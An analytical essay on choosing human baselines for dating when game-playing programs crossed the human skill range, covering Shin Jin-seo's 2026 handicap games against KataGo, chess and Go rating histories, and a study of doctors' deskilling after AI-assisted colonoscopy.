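Tencent upgraded its Go program Fine Art on 10 January 2018. A week later, the program gave a two-stone handicap to Ke Jie, who had faced AlphaGo the previous May, and won in 77 moves, about a third the length of an ordinary professional game. According to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*, Ke admitted Fine Art was as strong as he was even after giving him two stones. All 34 of the program's games against professionals since the upgrade had been played at this handicap.

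The professionals' four wins were 12% of the games, which is very low for players who started so far ahead. When Shin began his last game against KataGo with the same number of stones, his chance of winning was 99% by the engine's forecast. But a human has to keep the lead through a hundred or more decisions, and most of the professionals in 2018 couldn't.

### Shin's three games in July 2026

Shin chose the two-stone handicap because he thought that beating an engine on even terms was impossible, that three stones would favour him, and that two were worth a try, according to 이 (2026), *“2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, a preview on the Korean site Insight. Many people in Korean Go thought that even one win would be an achievement.

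Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and couldn't compute while Shin was thinking. It ran on four consumer graphics cards, Nvidia RTX 3090s. Shin got 50 million won for each game and another 50 million for each win, plus a luxury car for winning at least two. Professionals had played many two-stone games against engines, but Morse says none had been a serious match with serious prize money.

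| Date | Result for Shin | Points of the head start lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Resigned after 245 moves | All of them |
| 19 July | Won by 4.5 points | About 14 |
| 21 July | Won by 11.5 points | About 7 |

In the first game, KataGo approached a corner from unusually far away on move 3. Morse says Shin took this as a sign that the engine was choosing moves to trick him rather than the best moves. He played too defensively and his lead shrank. He then felt he had to attack, so he started a fight in the centre and lost it. A report in the newspaper 세계일보, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026), presented the result as another human failure to beat AI.

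For the second game Shin changed his approach and tried to leave KataGo as few options as possible. He opened with the "flying knife", a long, complicated corner sequence that fills a large part of the board. Morse calls it one of the few standard sequences in which a player must answer most moves locally, so KataGo had little chance to play elsewhere and mix it with other patterns. Professionals still make mistakes in it, but Shin had memorised the replies from his study of KataGo. He had planned this before his defeat. 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]*, a column in 파이낸셜뉴스, says that he had been preparing it for more than a month.

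The plan worked in the opening, but a hard fight followed in the middle game. Shin said afterwards that he had expected to lose at one point. He calmed himself, found the right move, and held on through the endgame.

The third game was much quieter. Shin avoided large fights, built territory along the top and in the centre, and kept counting the score until the end. He told reporters it had been hard to put aside his usual style and play defensively. He considered this his best game of the three, though the second gave him a greater sense of achievement.

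### Claims that Shin was first

Some coverage overstated how unusual Shin's wins were. Insight claimed in its preview that the strongest human had never taken two stones from an engine, which overlooks Ke's game in 2018. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but people had already beaten earlier versions, even without a handicap, by exploiting a specific flaw that later training largely repaired.

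천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, also in 세계일보, makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that Shin was the first player to beat KataGo in an official game. Human players given two stones had beaten other superhuman programs at least as early as the four wins against Fine Art.

### Whether humans gained on the engines

If Shin's chance of winning each game had been only 12%, like that of the professionals in 2018, he would have won at least two of his three games about 4% of the time. But that 12% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 34 games. A fairer calculation pools all 37 games, six of which the humans won, and gives a probability of about 6% that at least two of those six wins would fall among Shin's three games by luck. This is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker because the two sets of games differed in more than their dates.

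Fine Art faced a range of professionals, while KataGo faced only Shin, the best player in the world, who is unusually far ahead of his rivals. Comparing only the top players leaves Ke's one loss to Fine Art and Shin's two wins and one loss against KataGo, which are far too few games to measure a trend.

Other professionals don't seem to have caught up. Fine Art still gives them two stones on the Fox server, and Morse puts its winning rate at around 90%, or a little less against the very top players, which is close to the 88% of January 2018. KataGo had also won overwhelmingly when it gave professionals two stones before this series, according to the Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, as cited by 观察者网. So Shin's success may have more to do with Shin himself, or with the terms of the match, than with eight years of human progress.

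If Tencent has kept improving Fine Art, professionals would have had to improve too to keep winning one game in ten. Handicap games measure the gap between two players who may both be getting stronger, so they can't by themselves show how much the best humans have improved.

### How the match terms helped Shin

Time is one of the largest differences. Shin's five hours gave him more than two and a half minutes a move in a game as long as the third, compared with about a minute in the casual games, and he could save time for the hardest decisions. KataGo had at most about 37 minutes for that whole game. Extra time is not always enough, however. Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones in its matches, said that he lost to a version called Master in slow games, even with a four-stone head start.

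Shin also knew his opponent much better than the players of 2018 knew theirs. KataGo is free to download, so he could practice an opening against it for a month and learn how it responds. Ke, by contrast, played an upgraded version of Fine Art that was a week old.

The difference in programs, by contrast, probably makes Shin's wins more impressive, because the KataGo of 2026 had eight more years of development behind it and was almost certainly stronger on even terms than the Fine Art of 2018. But an engine that would win an even match isn't necessarily better at coming from behind. The best move against an equal opponent may be a quiet one that loses by 15 points instead of 16, while a slightly worse move that leads to a confusing fight has a better chance of beating a human.

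KataGo has a setting for handicap games. In training, one copy of the engine could search many continuations for each move, while its opponent, another copy, could search only a few. The stronger copy learned which complicated moves a weaker opponent fails to punish. With the setting on, KataGo plays more like the stronger copy and takes more risks.

Morse says the organisers turned some of these features down for the series. Shin noticed the effect, and thinks KataGo's pursuit of perfect moves can be a weakness because it doesn't play risky moves when it is behind. Morse thinks that in the second game the handicap setting would have made the fight harder for Shin and could have won it for KataGo.

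Morse can't explain KataGo's strange third move in the first game and considers it extremely unlikely without the handicap setting. If the setting had been active, Shin's only loss would also have been his only game against an engine set up to overturn a handicap. This is speculation, but a log of the engine's settings for each game would be enough to test it.

### From two stones to an even game

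Shin lost only 7 points of his lead in the third game. Morse notes that if this carried over to other conditions, Shin could take Black without giving komi and finish roughly level with KataGo, because Black's first move is worth about 7 points. Morse calls the idea absurd and doesn't believe it.

He is right not to, because a player who is ahead in Go can give up points to make the lead safer. With an 18-point lead, Shin often chose moves that lost him a little but avoided complications and left KataGo fewer places to start a fight. In an even game, the same moves would have put him behind. He would have had to accept the fights he avoided, and the one he started in the first game went badly.

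The fights are dangerous even for a player who calculates as well as the engine. Morse thinks that Shin read out sequences better than KataGo did in this series, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging the resulting positions. Shin might have to choose between a line that leaves him 9 points ahead and one that leaves him 7 ahead, with no reliable way to tell which is better. Either choice wins with a large head start, but a series of such choices would decide an even game.

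Shin's own estimate has not changed much. In an interview the day after the match, he said he didn't consider himself to have beaten the AI (김, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, in the newspaper 부산일보). He said an even game was still too hard, and a human who did everything possible would struggle to hold out. He added that he had gained confidence that the gap could be narrowed.

Studies of professional openings suggest that this might happen slowly. Shin and colleagues measured an improvement after 2016 that adds up to slightly more than one point on the board by move 60. That is about a seventeenth of a two-stone head start, too small for any three-game handicap series to detect. If the better result in 2026 does reflect human progress, most of that progress must be in parts of the game the opening studies didn't cover, such as protecting a lead.

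### A better measurement

The sponsors hope to hold the match every year against whoever is top-ranked at the time. Morse has heard that next time KataGo may use its handicap setting and be allowed to compute during the human's turns, while still giving two stones. If the human keeps winning, the handicap may shrink.

This should make for good contests, but using a stronger KataGo each year would hide any improvement in the humans. To measure it, the organisers would need to keep the same version of the engine, graphics cards and time limits, and change only the handicap. They could use komi to adjust it by three or four points at a time, as the old Honinbo matches did. Once the human was winning about half the games, the handicap would measure the human's strength against that engine, so a fall from 18 points to 14 over several years would show that the best human had improved.

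Engines may have little room left to improve. Morse believes that KataGo would lose to a perfect player by less than 14 points, and perhaps by no more than 7 or 8, because games between top engines are now extremely close. That inference is shaky, because two engines with the same misconceptions would also play close games, however far both were from perfect play, and leading Go engines have learned in similar ways. But if Morse is right, engines can't get much stronger, and from now on a smaller handicap would mostly reflect better human play.

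## How a rising human ceiling moves the crossing date

The best players have probably improved since programs passed them, but nobody knows by how much. The effect on the crossing date also depends on how fast the programs were improving. Raising the human ceiling by 30 points delays the crossing by three years if the best program is gaining 10 points a year when it reaches the top of the human range, but by only eleven days if it is gaining 1,000 points a year.

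### The formulas

Suppose one scale measures the strength of both humans and programs. The best program starts at *M*₀ and gains *m* points a year, so its strength after *t* years is *M*₀ + *mt*. The human ceiling starts higher, at *H*₀.

On the fixed baseline the ceiling stays at *H*₀, and the program reaches it after

*t* = (*H*₀ − *M*₀) / *m* years.

On the contemporaneous baseline the ceiling can move. If humans gain *h* points a year throughout, the gap closes by only *m* − *h* points a year, and the crossing takes

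*t* = (*H*₀ − *M*₀) / (*m* − *h*) years.

On the post-AI baseline, the program must reach *H*₁, the level humans attain after learning from superhuman AI. That takes (*H*₁ − *M*₀) / *m* years, which is (*H*₁ − *H*₀) / *m* years longer than on the fixed baseline.

Take a program that starts 1,000 points below the best human and gains 50 a year. On the fixed baseline it crosses after 20 years, and a post-AI ceiling 100 points higher adds two more. On the contemporaneous baseline the wait depends on how fast humans improve:

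| Human gain per year | Years until the crossing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 25 | 40 |
| 40 | 100 |
| 45 | 200 |
| 50 or more | No crossing |

A rising human ceiling lengthens the wait for the crossing by a factor of *m* / (*m* − *h*), where *m* is the program's rate of improvement and *h* is the humans' rate. The wait doubles when humans improve half as fast as the program. Slow human progress delays the crossing only a little, but progress nearly as fast as the program's can delay it for generations.

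"No crossing" assumes that humans keep improving forever. If they stop at *H*₁, the program passes them no later than when it reaches *H*₁, so the contemporaneous date can't be later than the post-AI date.

In Go, professionals' measured play hardly improved until after programs had passed them. The human ceiling was therefore still at *H*₀ when the crossing happened, and the contemporaneous and fixed baselines give the same date, however much players improved later.

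Chess is more complicated, because players can learn from machines that are not yet superhuman. Suppose the best players start gaining 10 points a year when the best program is 200 points behind and gaining 43 a year. The program then needs 6.1 years to catch up instead of 4.7, a delay of about 17 months.

The human ceiling can also fall, as it did in English draughts. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the crossing to 1994, using match results rather than ratings. That year the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. Tinsley was far better than any rival, so his death in 1995 lowered the contemporaneous ceiling enough that Chinook could surpass it without improving.

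Draughts also has a known upper limit. In 2007 computer scientists worked out how either side can guarantee a draw from the starting position. No human can do better than perfect play, so learning from programs could delay the crossing by at most 13 years.

### Chess in 2006

The chess estimate from AI Impacts starts in 1957 with a program that played at about 800, the level of a human beginner. It ends in 2006 with Rybka 1.2, rated 2902 on the Swedish list of chess programs. That is a gain of about 2,100 points in 49 years, or about 43 a year.

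The highest human rating up to then was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014, is 31 points higher. Using Carlsen's rating as the ceiling instead of Kasparov's delays the crossing by a little under nine months, the time a program gaining 43 points a year needs to close that gap. The year of the crossing doesn't change, because Rybka's 2902 was above both ratings and would also be above a future human rating of 2900.

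This calculation attributes all 31 points to engines, although someone might have overtaken Kasparov without them. It could also understate the improvement, since ratings don't rise when everyone gets better together. But moving the date by ten years would take an improvement of about 430 points, enough for today's best player to score 92% against Kasparov at his peak. Elite players' accuracy has risen too modestly to suggest a gain that large.

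The 43-point average also covers half a century, but the delay depends only on how fast programs were improving around 2006. After that year, the top rating on the Swedish list rose about 47 points a year, reaching 3558 by July 2020. At that rate, programs gained 31 points in eight months. The early figures are less reliable. AI Impacts took the early rating of 800 from a graph that gives no source, and another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 around 1950. If the average is calculated from that machine's rating instead, the gain is 34 points a year and the delay is 11 months.

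Rybka's and Kasparov's ratings may not be comparable, which is a bigger uncertainty. Kasparov earned his against other people on FIDE's list, while Rybka's comes from the separate Swedish list, and 2851 may not mean the same strength on both. If the Swedish list overrated programs by 100 points, Rybka's corrected rating was 2802, and programs passed Kasparov's peak about a year later than AI Impacts estimates. An error of that size also shifts every date on the trend line by more than two years, about three times the delay from Carlsen's improvement.

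### Deep Blue in 1997

Deep Blue beat Kasparov nine years before Rybka's rating passed his. Deep Blue scored 3½ points out of 6, or 58%, which corresponds to a rating about 58 points above Kasparov's. Kasparov was officially rated 2795 at the time, so Deep Blue performed at about 2853.

| Baseline | Human ceiling | Deep Blue's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporaneous: Kasparov in 1997 | 2795 | +58 |
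| Fixed: Kasparov's peak, reached in 1999 | 2851 | +2 |
| Post-AI: Carlsen in 2014 | 2882 | −29 |

At face value, then, Deep Blue was superhuman in 1997 but wouldn't be by Carlsen's standard. Whether it counts as superhuman on the fixed baseline depends on the cut-off date, because Kasparov peaked after the match but before PC engines became superhuman.

Six games are too few to support such fine distinctions. The standard error of Deep Blue's score is about 14 percentage points, or roughly ±100 Elo. Deep Blue may have been weaker than Kasparov was in 1997, or stronger than Carlsen at his peak. IBM retired the machine after the match, so there are no later games to narrow the estimate.

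Deep Blue also shows that a straight line can fit an individual program badly. A line starting at 800 in 1957 and rising 43 points a year reaches about 2520 in 1997. Deep Blue was more than 300 points above that, or nearly eight years ahead. It ran on chips that IBM had designed for chess, while Rybka ran on an ordinary computer. The choice between Deep Blue and Rybka moves the crossing by nine years, compared with less than one year for the choice between Kasparov's peak and Carlsen's.

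### Go in 2017

Grace dates the Go crossing to 2017 without using human ratings. AlphaGo's three wins over Ke Jie that May could have been luck, but AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October, won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, AlphaGo Zero would beat him more than half the time.

The 11% comes from multiplying odds, as in the Elo rating system. The October version's odds against the May version were 89 to 11. If the May version's odds against Ke were 11 to 89, the October version and Ke would be evenly matched, so any better odds for the May version against Ke make the October version the favourite.

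This assumes that a program's advantage over a related program carries over to humans, which may not be true. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warn in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, that AlphaGo's ratings are unrealistically high when based only on games between its versions. A program trained against itself may learn to exploit its own habits. The researchers therefore included the matches against two human professionals, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, in the rating calculation.

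Grace's conclusion still holds when judged by games against people. A version called AlphaGo Master won 60 straight online games around New Year 2017. If its average win rate in such games had been below 95%, the probability of 60 straight wins would have been below 5%. A 95% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 510 Elo points. The online games were fast, which probably favoured the program, but Master also beat Ke at a slower pace.

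In the ratings below, those for the programs were published by Silver and colleagues, and those for humans are from Go Ratings, a website that ranks professionals by their results.

| Date | Program or player | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3144 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3739 |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 4858 |
| September 2017 | Ke Jie | 3680 |
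| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 5185 |
| June 2019 | Shin Jin-seo | 3681 |
| September 2020 | Shin Jin-seo | 3800 |
| May 2024 | Shin Jin-seo | 3863 |

The human record rose by 183 points, from Ke's 3680 to Shin's 3863, which isn't nearly enough to change the year of the crossing. Master was almost 1,000 points above Shin's 2024 rating, and AlphaGo Zero was more than 1,300 above it. When AlphaGo Zero appeared, *truth from zero* (2017), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, put the program's lead over the best humans at more than 1,500 points. At face value, these ratings mean that a human would have to pass 5185 to move the crossing beyond October 2017.

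### The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol

The year 2016 is more doubtful because Ke, not Lee, was the top-ranked player when Lee lost. During the match, Ke said that "AlphaGo is weaker than me", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGO AI to take on the reigning Go world champion* (2016). After his defeat, Lee also said that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans", according to the German broadcaster DW.

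China Daily's *AlphaGo now world's No 1 Go player* (2016) reported that Go Ratings put AlphaGo above Ke only in July 2016, four months after its match against Lee. AlphaGo had played no public games in between, but its rating could still change because the website adjusts a player's rating when past opponents' ratings change. If Lee did well against other people, AlphaGo's rating rose too. The contemporaneous crossing date on this list therefore depended partly on games AlphaGo didn't play.

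DeepMind later rated AlphaGo Lee at 3739, which made it stronger than any human of its time, but it would not be superhuman today. Shin's rating of 3863 is 124 points higher, so he would be expected to win about two games in three against it. He passed the program's rating in 2020. Three wins in a row took him to 3751 that June, according to *Shin Jinseo*, a Go forum discussion (AloneAgainstAll, 2020). Ke's personal best was still 3715 that September, when Shin became the first human to reach 3800.

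Shin's success against KataGo with two handicap stones somewhat supports this ranking. DeepMind estimated that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. If KataGo is at least as strong as Master, Shin is closer to the top programs than AlphaGo Lee was. But the three-stone figure comes from games between programs, and a program may handle a handicap much better or worse than a person.

The weak point is AlphaGo's published rating of 3739. AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in Seoul, an 80% score, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. If Lee was at roughly 3500, that puts AlphaGo at about 3740, almost exactly the published rating. Silver and colleagues also used games between programs, but those mostly show the gaps between programs rather than their strength relative to people. The link to the human scale depends largely on the five games with Lee and a match with Fan Hui, a much weaker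 professional.

Five games leave a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for AlphaGo's chance of beating Lee runs from 28% to above 99%. In Elo terms, the program could have been 160 points weaker than Lee or more than 900 points stronger, so Shin's lead of 124 points falls well within that range.

Go players noticed the problem at the time. In the forum thread *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock*, a British player called Uberdude objected to a DeepMind graph that put the program far above 4000. He calculated that with a rating of 4000 against Lee's 3500, AlphaGo would win 95% of its games and have a 78% chance of winning the match 5–0, and he concluded that it didn't look that strong. The published rating of 3739 suggests he was right, but his argument was not decisive, since a program with a 95% chance in each game would still win a five-game match 4–1 about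 one time in five. He also pointed out that AlphaGo lost its one game because of a single move far below its usual standard.

If Shin is stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the post-AI date is later than March 2016, but probably not by much. AlphaGo gained 1,119 points between Lee's match and Master's online games less than ten months later, or about 115 points a month. At that steady pace, it would have passed Shin's 2024 rating in April 2016. But most of the gain could have come late in the year, which would put the date closer to Master's appearance around New Year 2017.

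If Go programs had climbed steadily from zero on this scale in 1987 to 3739 by 2016, they would have gained about 129 points a year. At that rate, Shin's extra 124 points would have delayed the crossing by almost a year instead of a month. The average rate over the whole human range is the wrong one to use when programs speed up sharply near the top, as they did in Go.

### Ratings that do not share a scale

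AlphaGo's rating of 3739 and Shin's of 3863 can't be compared directly, even though they look as if they belong on one list. DeepMind tied its scale to human ratings in 2015 and 2016, and the Go Ratings website has kept updating its own since then. The difference between scales is more obvious in Shin's own ratings, where a gap of about 6,600 points doesn't measure improvement. He had about 3860 on Go Ratings in 2024, while 박 (2026), in *'10월 상금만 5억원' 신진서, 83개월 연속 바둑 랭킹 1위*, reports that the Korean Baduk Association's list gave him 10,474 points in November 2026.

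The human record can change retroactively even on a single list, because Go Ratings recalculates players' past strength whenever new results come in. In January 2018, a contributor to emeraldemon's forum thread *Park Junghwan is The Best* wrote that Park's 3647 was the highest rating any human had reached. Uberdude replied that the website had shown Ke at 3680 the previous September, but had since lowered that figure because Ke's later losses suggested he had not been that strong. A post-AI baseline taken from this list therefore depends on when someone looks it up, as well as on how strong humans have become.

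A rising record may also reflect inflation, in which everyone's rating drifts upward without anyone playing better. A contributor to *Shin Jinseo* (2019), an earlier part of the discussion that AloneAgainstAll joined, raised this possibility when Shin reached 3681. Park's ratings suggest that the record rose mainly because Shin pulled away from everyone else, not because of inflation. Park went from 3647 in January 2018 to only 3669 in June 2024, while Shin gained hundreds of points.

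But the list would not show an improvement that all professionals shared. If they all became 100 points stronger after 2016, their ratings against one another would stay the same, while AlphaGo Lee's strength would not change. Shin's real advantage over the program would then be about 224 points instead of 124. Games between them would measure the difference, but DeepMind never released the program.

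The Decision Quality Index (DQI) does measure shared improvement, but it can be converted into Elo points only tentatively. A rough calculation for the opening gives a professional from after 2016 a 68% chance of beating an otherwise equal one from before, which corresponds to a lead of about 130 points.

The conversion doesn't work, because the 68% is an engine's forecast. Human professionals lose several percentage points per move on average, so many of them would lose the advantage before the game ends. The figure also describes professionals in general, so the best player may have gained more or less.

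The crossing date hardly depends on how much the best humans improved. Even if they had gained the full 130 points, AlphaGo in 2016 would have made up the difference in about five weeks.

### If beginners improve too

AI Impacts wanted to know how long programs took to cross the whole human range, so the bottom of the range matters as much as the top. Beginners can learn from engines too. If beginners improve, a program reaches their level later, which shortens the crossing.

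Let the ceiling rise by *c* points and the beginner level by *b*. The length of the crossing then changes by

*c* / (program's yearly gain near the top) − *b* / (program's yearly gain near the bottom).

If a chess program gains 43 points a year at both ends of the human range, Carlsen's extra 31 points lengthen the crossing by nearly nine months. If beginners had also improved by 100 points over the same period, that would shorten the crossing by 28 months, making it about 19 months shorter overall even though both groups had become stronger. If both groups had gained 100 points, the crossing would take just as long, but the program would enter and leave the human range 28 months later.

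In Go, an equal improvement for every human would shorten the crossing from beginner level to the best player, because programs improved slowly at the bottom of that range and very fast at the top. If programs gained 50 points a year in the 1980s and every human were 100 points stronger, programs would have reached beginner level two years later than they did, but the date they passed the best player would move by less than a month.

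Whether beginners have improved depends on who counts as a beginner. Grace's Go range starts at 30 kyu, the rank of someone who has just learned the rules, and an engine can't have taught that person much. It could have taught more to a typical player with a year of practice, who may have had an engine on their phone the whole time. Elo ratings can't show whether chess beginners have improved, because a player rated 800 today may be stronger than one rated 800 in 1990 if the whole pool has improved.

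The historical record for Go is too thin to show the effect of a rising human ceiling. The first Go program dates from 1968, and Grace can say only that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. The crossing therefore took between 30 and 49 years, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the early programs, which seldom played in tournaments and so had no ratings.

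## Which human baseline should define the range

The choice of baseline moves the crossing date by less than a year in chess and Go, because programs were improving fast when they passed the best players. The choice would matter more for a skill in which programs improve slowly or people learn a great deal from them. It also determines whether the date marks when a program passed what humans achieved on their own, today's champion, or what humans can learn.

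### The fixed baseline and its cut-off year

A fixed baseline doesn't depend on the programs it is compared with. What players have learned from engines since 1999 can't change Garry Kasparov's peak rating of 2851, so anyone who repeats the comparison with the same rating lists will get the same crossing date. They need to save a copy of the lists, though, because some websites recalculate old ratings.

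Researchers still have to choose the last year of human ratings to include in the baseline. Chess has no obvious cut-off, because players used engines long before engines could beat the champion. A cut-off in 2006, the crossing year, gives a ceiling of 2851, Kasparov's rating. A stricter cut-off in 1977, when chess computers first went on sale in the West, gives 2785, Bobby Fischer's rating from 1972. At the rate programs were improving, the 66-point difference shifts the crossing date by about 18 months. Go is easier, because any cut-off in the two years before Leela Zero gives nearly the same ceiling. Where the right year is unclear, researchers can calculate the crossing date for two or three cut-offs and publish all the results.

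Go professionals seemed to have reached a hard limit before engines arrived, but Karlsson points out that they then improved, so the plateau can't have been a limit of human ability. He compares this to the four-minute mile, which the best runners narrowly missed for decades until Roger Bannister ran it and others soon followed. He concludes that even in very competitive fields, people may perform far below what is possible. If so, a fixed baseline records only the level at which players had plateaued.

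Karlsson is right that the plateau wasn't a hard limit, but the Go data don't show that players had been far below their potential. The measured gain in the opening is worth slightly more than one point on the board. Karlsson first wrote that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest had been before AI, but corrected this after the writer Gwern pointed out that he had misread the graph. He had taken the band around the curve to be the spread of the players, when it showed the uncertainty in their average.

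The comparison with Bannister also fits Go badly. On Karlsson's account, other runners needed only to see that someone had run a four-minute mile. Go professionals had seen AlphaGo win, but most improved only once they could study with a strong engine at home. This suggests they had lacked a good enough teacher. The best human play before AI was the highest level people had reached with human teachers, which is a reasonable standard for dating AI progress as long as nobody calls it the limit of human ability.

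### The contemporaneous baseline and skill learned from engines

Only the contemporaneous baseline can be tested with a new match, since nobody can arrange one with the Kasparov of 1999. The best player alive can play the best program on agreed terms, and enough games will show which is stronger now.

Today's players are a difficult baseline because part of their skill comes from engines, as Shin's second game against KataGo shows. Morse told Lantz that KataGo entered the long corner sequence because it evaluated the fight as very hard for the opponent. It would have been hard for someone working it out for the first time, but Shin had memorised KataGo's own answers. His win therefore partly reflects what he had learned from KataGo.

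Whether today's players learned from AI doesn't matter for deciding who would win today. Players have always learned from teachers and books, and nobody discounts Kasparov's strength because he had trainers. Their training does matter when comparing matches from different years to measure how fast programs are improving. Players in 2026 have had better teachers than players in 2016 had, so a program that stayed the same would appear to get worse. For example, the AlphaGo that beat Lee would probably look weaker against Shin.

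### The post-AI baseline and dates that stay open

If players improve when they get a better teacher, their earlier results understate what people can do. The post-AI baseline comes closest to measuring human ability with the best teaching available. In chess, the closest equivalent is Magnus Carlsen's record rating, which AI Impacts suspects engines helped him reach.

This baseline is never final. A child who began studying with KataGo in 2019 at age six will be 25 in 2038, so the first generation to grow up with strong Go engines won't reach its best years until the late 2030s. By then, it may have better engines to learn from.

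Engines also may not be the only cause of a higher record. Karlsson writes that the newest young chess grandmasters reached that level largely by playing online speed chess for ten or more hours a day. He thinks engines encouraged this way of training, but fast internet connections and a large supply of opponents must have helped too. A post-AI baseline includes all these influences.

How much the open date matters depends on how much programs improved after the crossing. In chess and Go they became far stronger than any human, so even a large future human gain would move the date by only months. If programs had instead stopped improving just after they passed the best human, a small human gain could put people back in front, and on the post-AI baseline the crossing would not have happened yet.

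### Why playing with an engine is different

A post-AI baseline includes what players have learned from engines, but not engine help during the game. A player who can consult an engine on every move can match its strength by copying its moves. The engine could then never be clearly stronger than the human and engine together, so no crossing would occur unless someone built a better program than the one the player was using.

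The same problem comes up in tests of general AI systems. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose that humans and AI systems take the same tests under the same conditions, with access to the same tools. They also describe the drawbacks of counting tools as part of a system's ability. Counting them is like deciding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. And a test of historical knowledge that allows web searches measures how well the test-taker can search.

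The same-tools rule doesn't work in a board game, because the tool that would help the human most is the program being tested. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at planning AI research experiments, has a better rule. Everyone uses the same AI agent to write the code, but the human experts may not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. People share tools for work the test doesn't measure and do the measured work unaided. By that standard, Shin could use a computer to keep the clock or record the game, and he could play any move he had memorised from KataGo, but he couldn't look one up during the game.

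### Whether the range should cover trained people only

The bottom of the human range is a choice, as the top is. The Go range that Grace uses starts at 30 kyu, the level of people who have just learned the rules, and programs took more than 30 years to cross that range.

Much of that range reflects practice rather than differences between people. An alternative is to measure the range of skill people would reach after extensive training. As a rough guess, a typical person could reach a few dan as an amateur, the level of a strong club player, and the range from an unusually weak trained player to the best in the world might be about ten handicap stones. Grace's range is far wider, since it runs from 30 kyu to 7 dan, the top amateur rank, and covers about 36 ranks worth roughly one stone each.

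Programs would have crossed the narrower range in much less time. The best Go program of 1997, which beat a child with the help of an 11-stone head start, was probably more than ten stones weaker than the best professional. If so, programs crossed the ten-stone range in under 20 years.

The narrower range has an advantage for forecasters because the people whose jobs AI might affect are mostly trained. Almost any program will take longer to go from just having learned the rules to being the best in the world than to overtake people who have all practised for years. AI Impacts observes that human performance varies widely on the tasks people care about, even though human brains are extremely similar. Differences in practice are one likely reason.

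The main problem is that nobody has measured the range of trained ability, since most people never train seriously at Go. Those who do are unlikely to be typical, so the ten-stone figure is a guess. "Extensive training" also means something different in 2026 than it did in 1990. If it includes daily work with an engine, both the bottom and the top of the range move up, and researchers still have to choose a year. Those who want the narrower range could start it at an observed level, such as the level of players who have competed in tournaments for at least five years, and keep that level fixed.

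A short crossing may also reflect how fast developers increased their spending. By one rough estimate, doubling the size of a Go network at around AlphaZero's strength adds about one stone, so ten stones would take ten doublings, or a network about a thousand times as large. A company that suddenly multiplies its spending can cover much of that distance in a year. Such a jump is harder to repeat in a field that already spends heavily on its largest systems, so the last stage of Go may not be a reliable guide to the speed of later crossings.

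The top of the range can also be hard to find outside games. *TasteVal* paid its experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before they began, then had at least two people attempt each task and used the best attempt as the human baseline. But the better of two randomly chosen experts would on average outperform only about two thirds of all experts, and two randomly chosen grandmasters would almost never include the world champion. Burnell and colleagues suggest comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, but caution that the uncertainty around the highest score in such a sample is hard to quantify. Chess and Go avoid most of this problem because the best players enter tournaments and are rated on their results.

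### When the human baseline falls

Go professionals improved after they began working with AI, but people can also get worse. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100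 examinations at each centre, while doctors were getting used to the system.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

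The choice of baseline changes the apparent effect of the AI. Doctors using AI found adenomas in a share of examinations that was 2.9 percentage points higher than for doctors working without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than for the same group of doctors before AI arrived. Chance could explain either difference, but Budzyń and colleagues reasonably warn that some of the benefit reported in earlier randomised trials may have come from a decline in the comparison group, if the doctors in those trials also switched between working with and without AI.

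The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have inspected each patient less carefully, and the researchers had no data on inspection times. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal and suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

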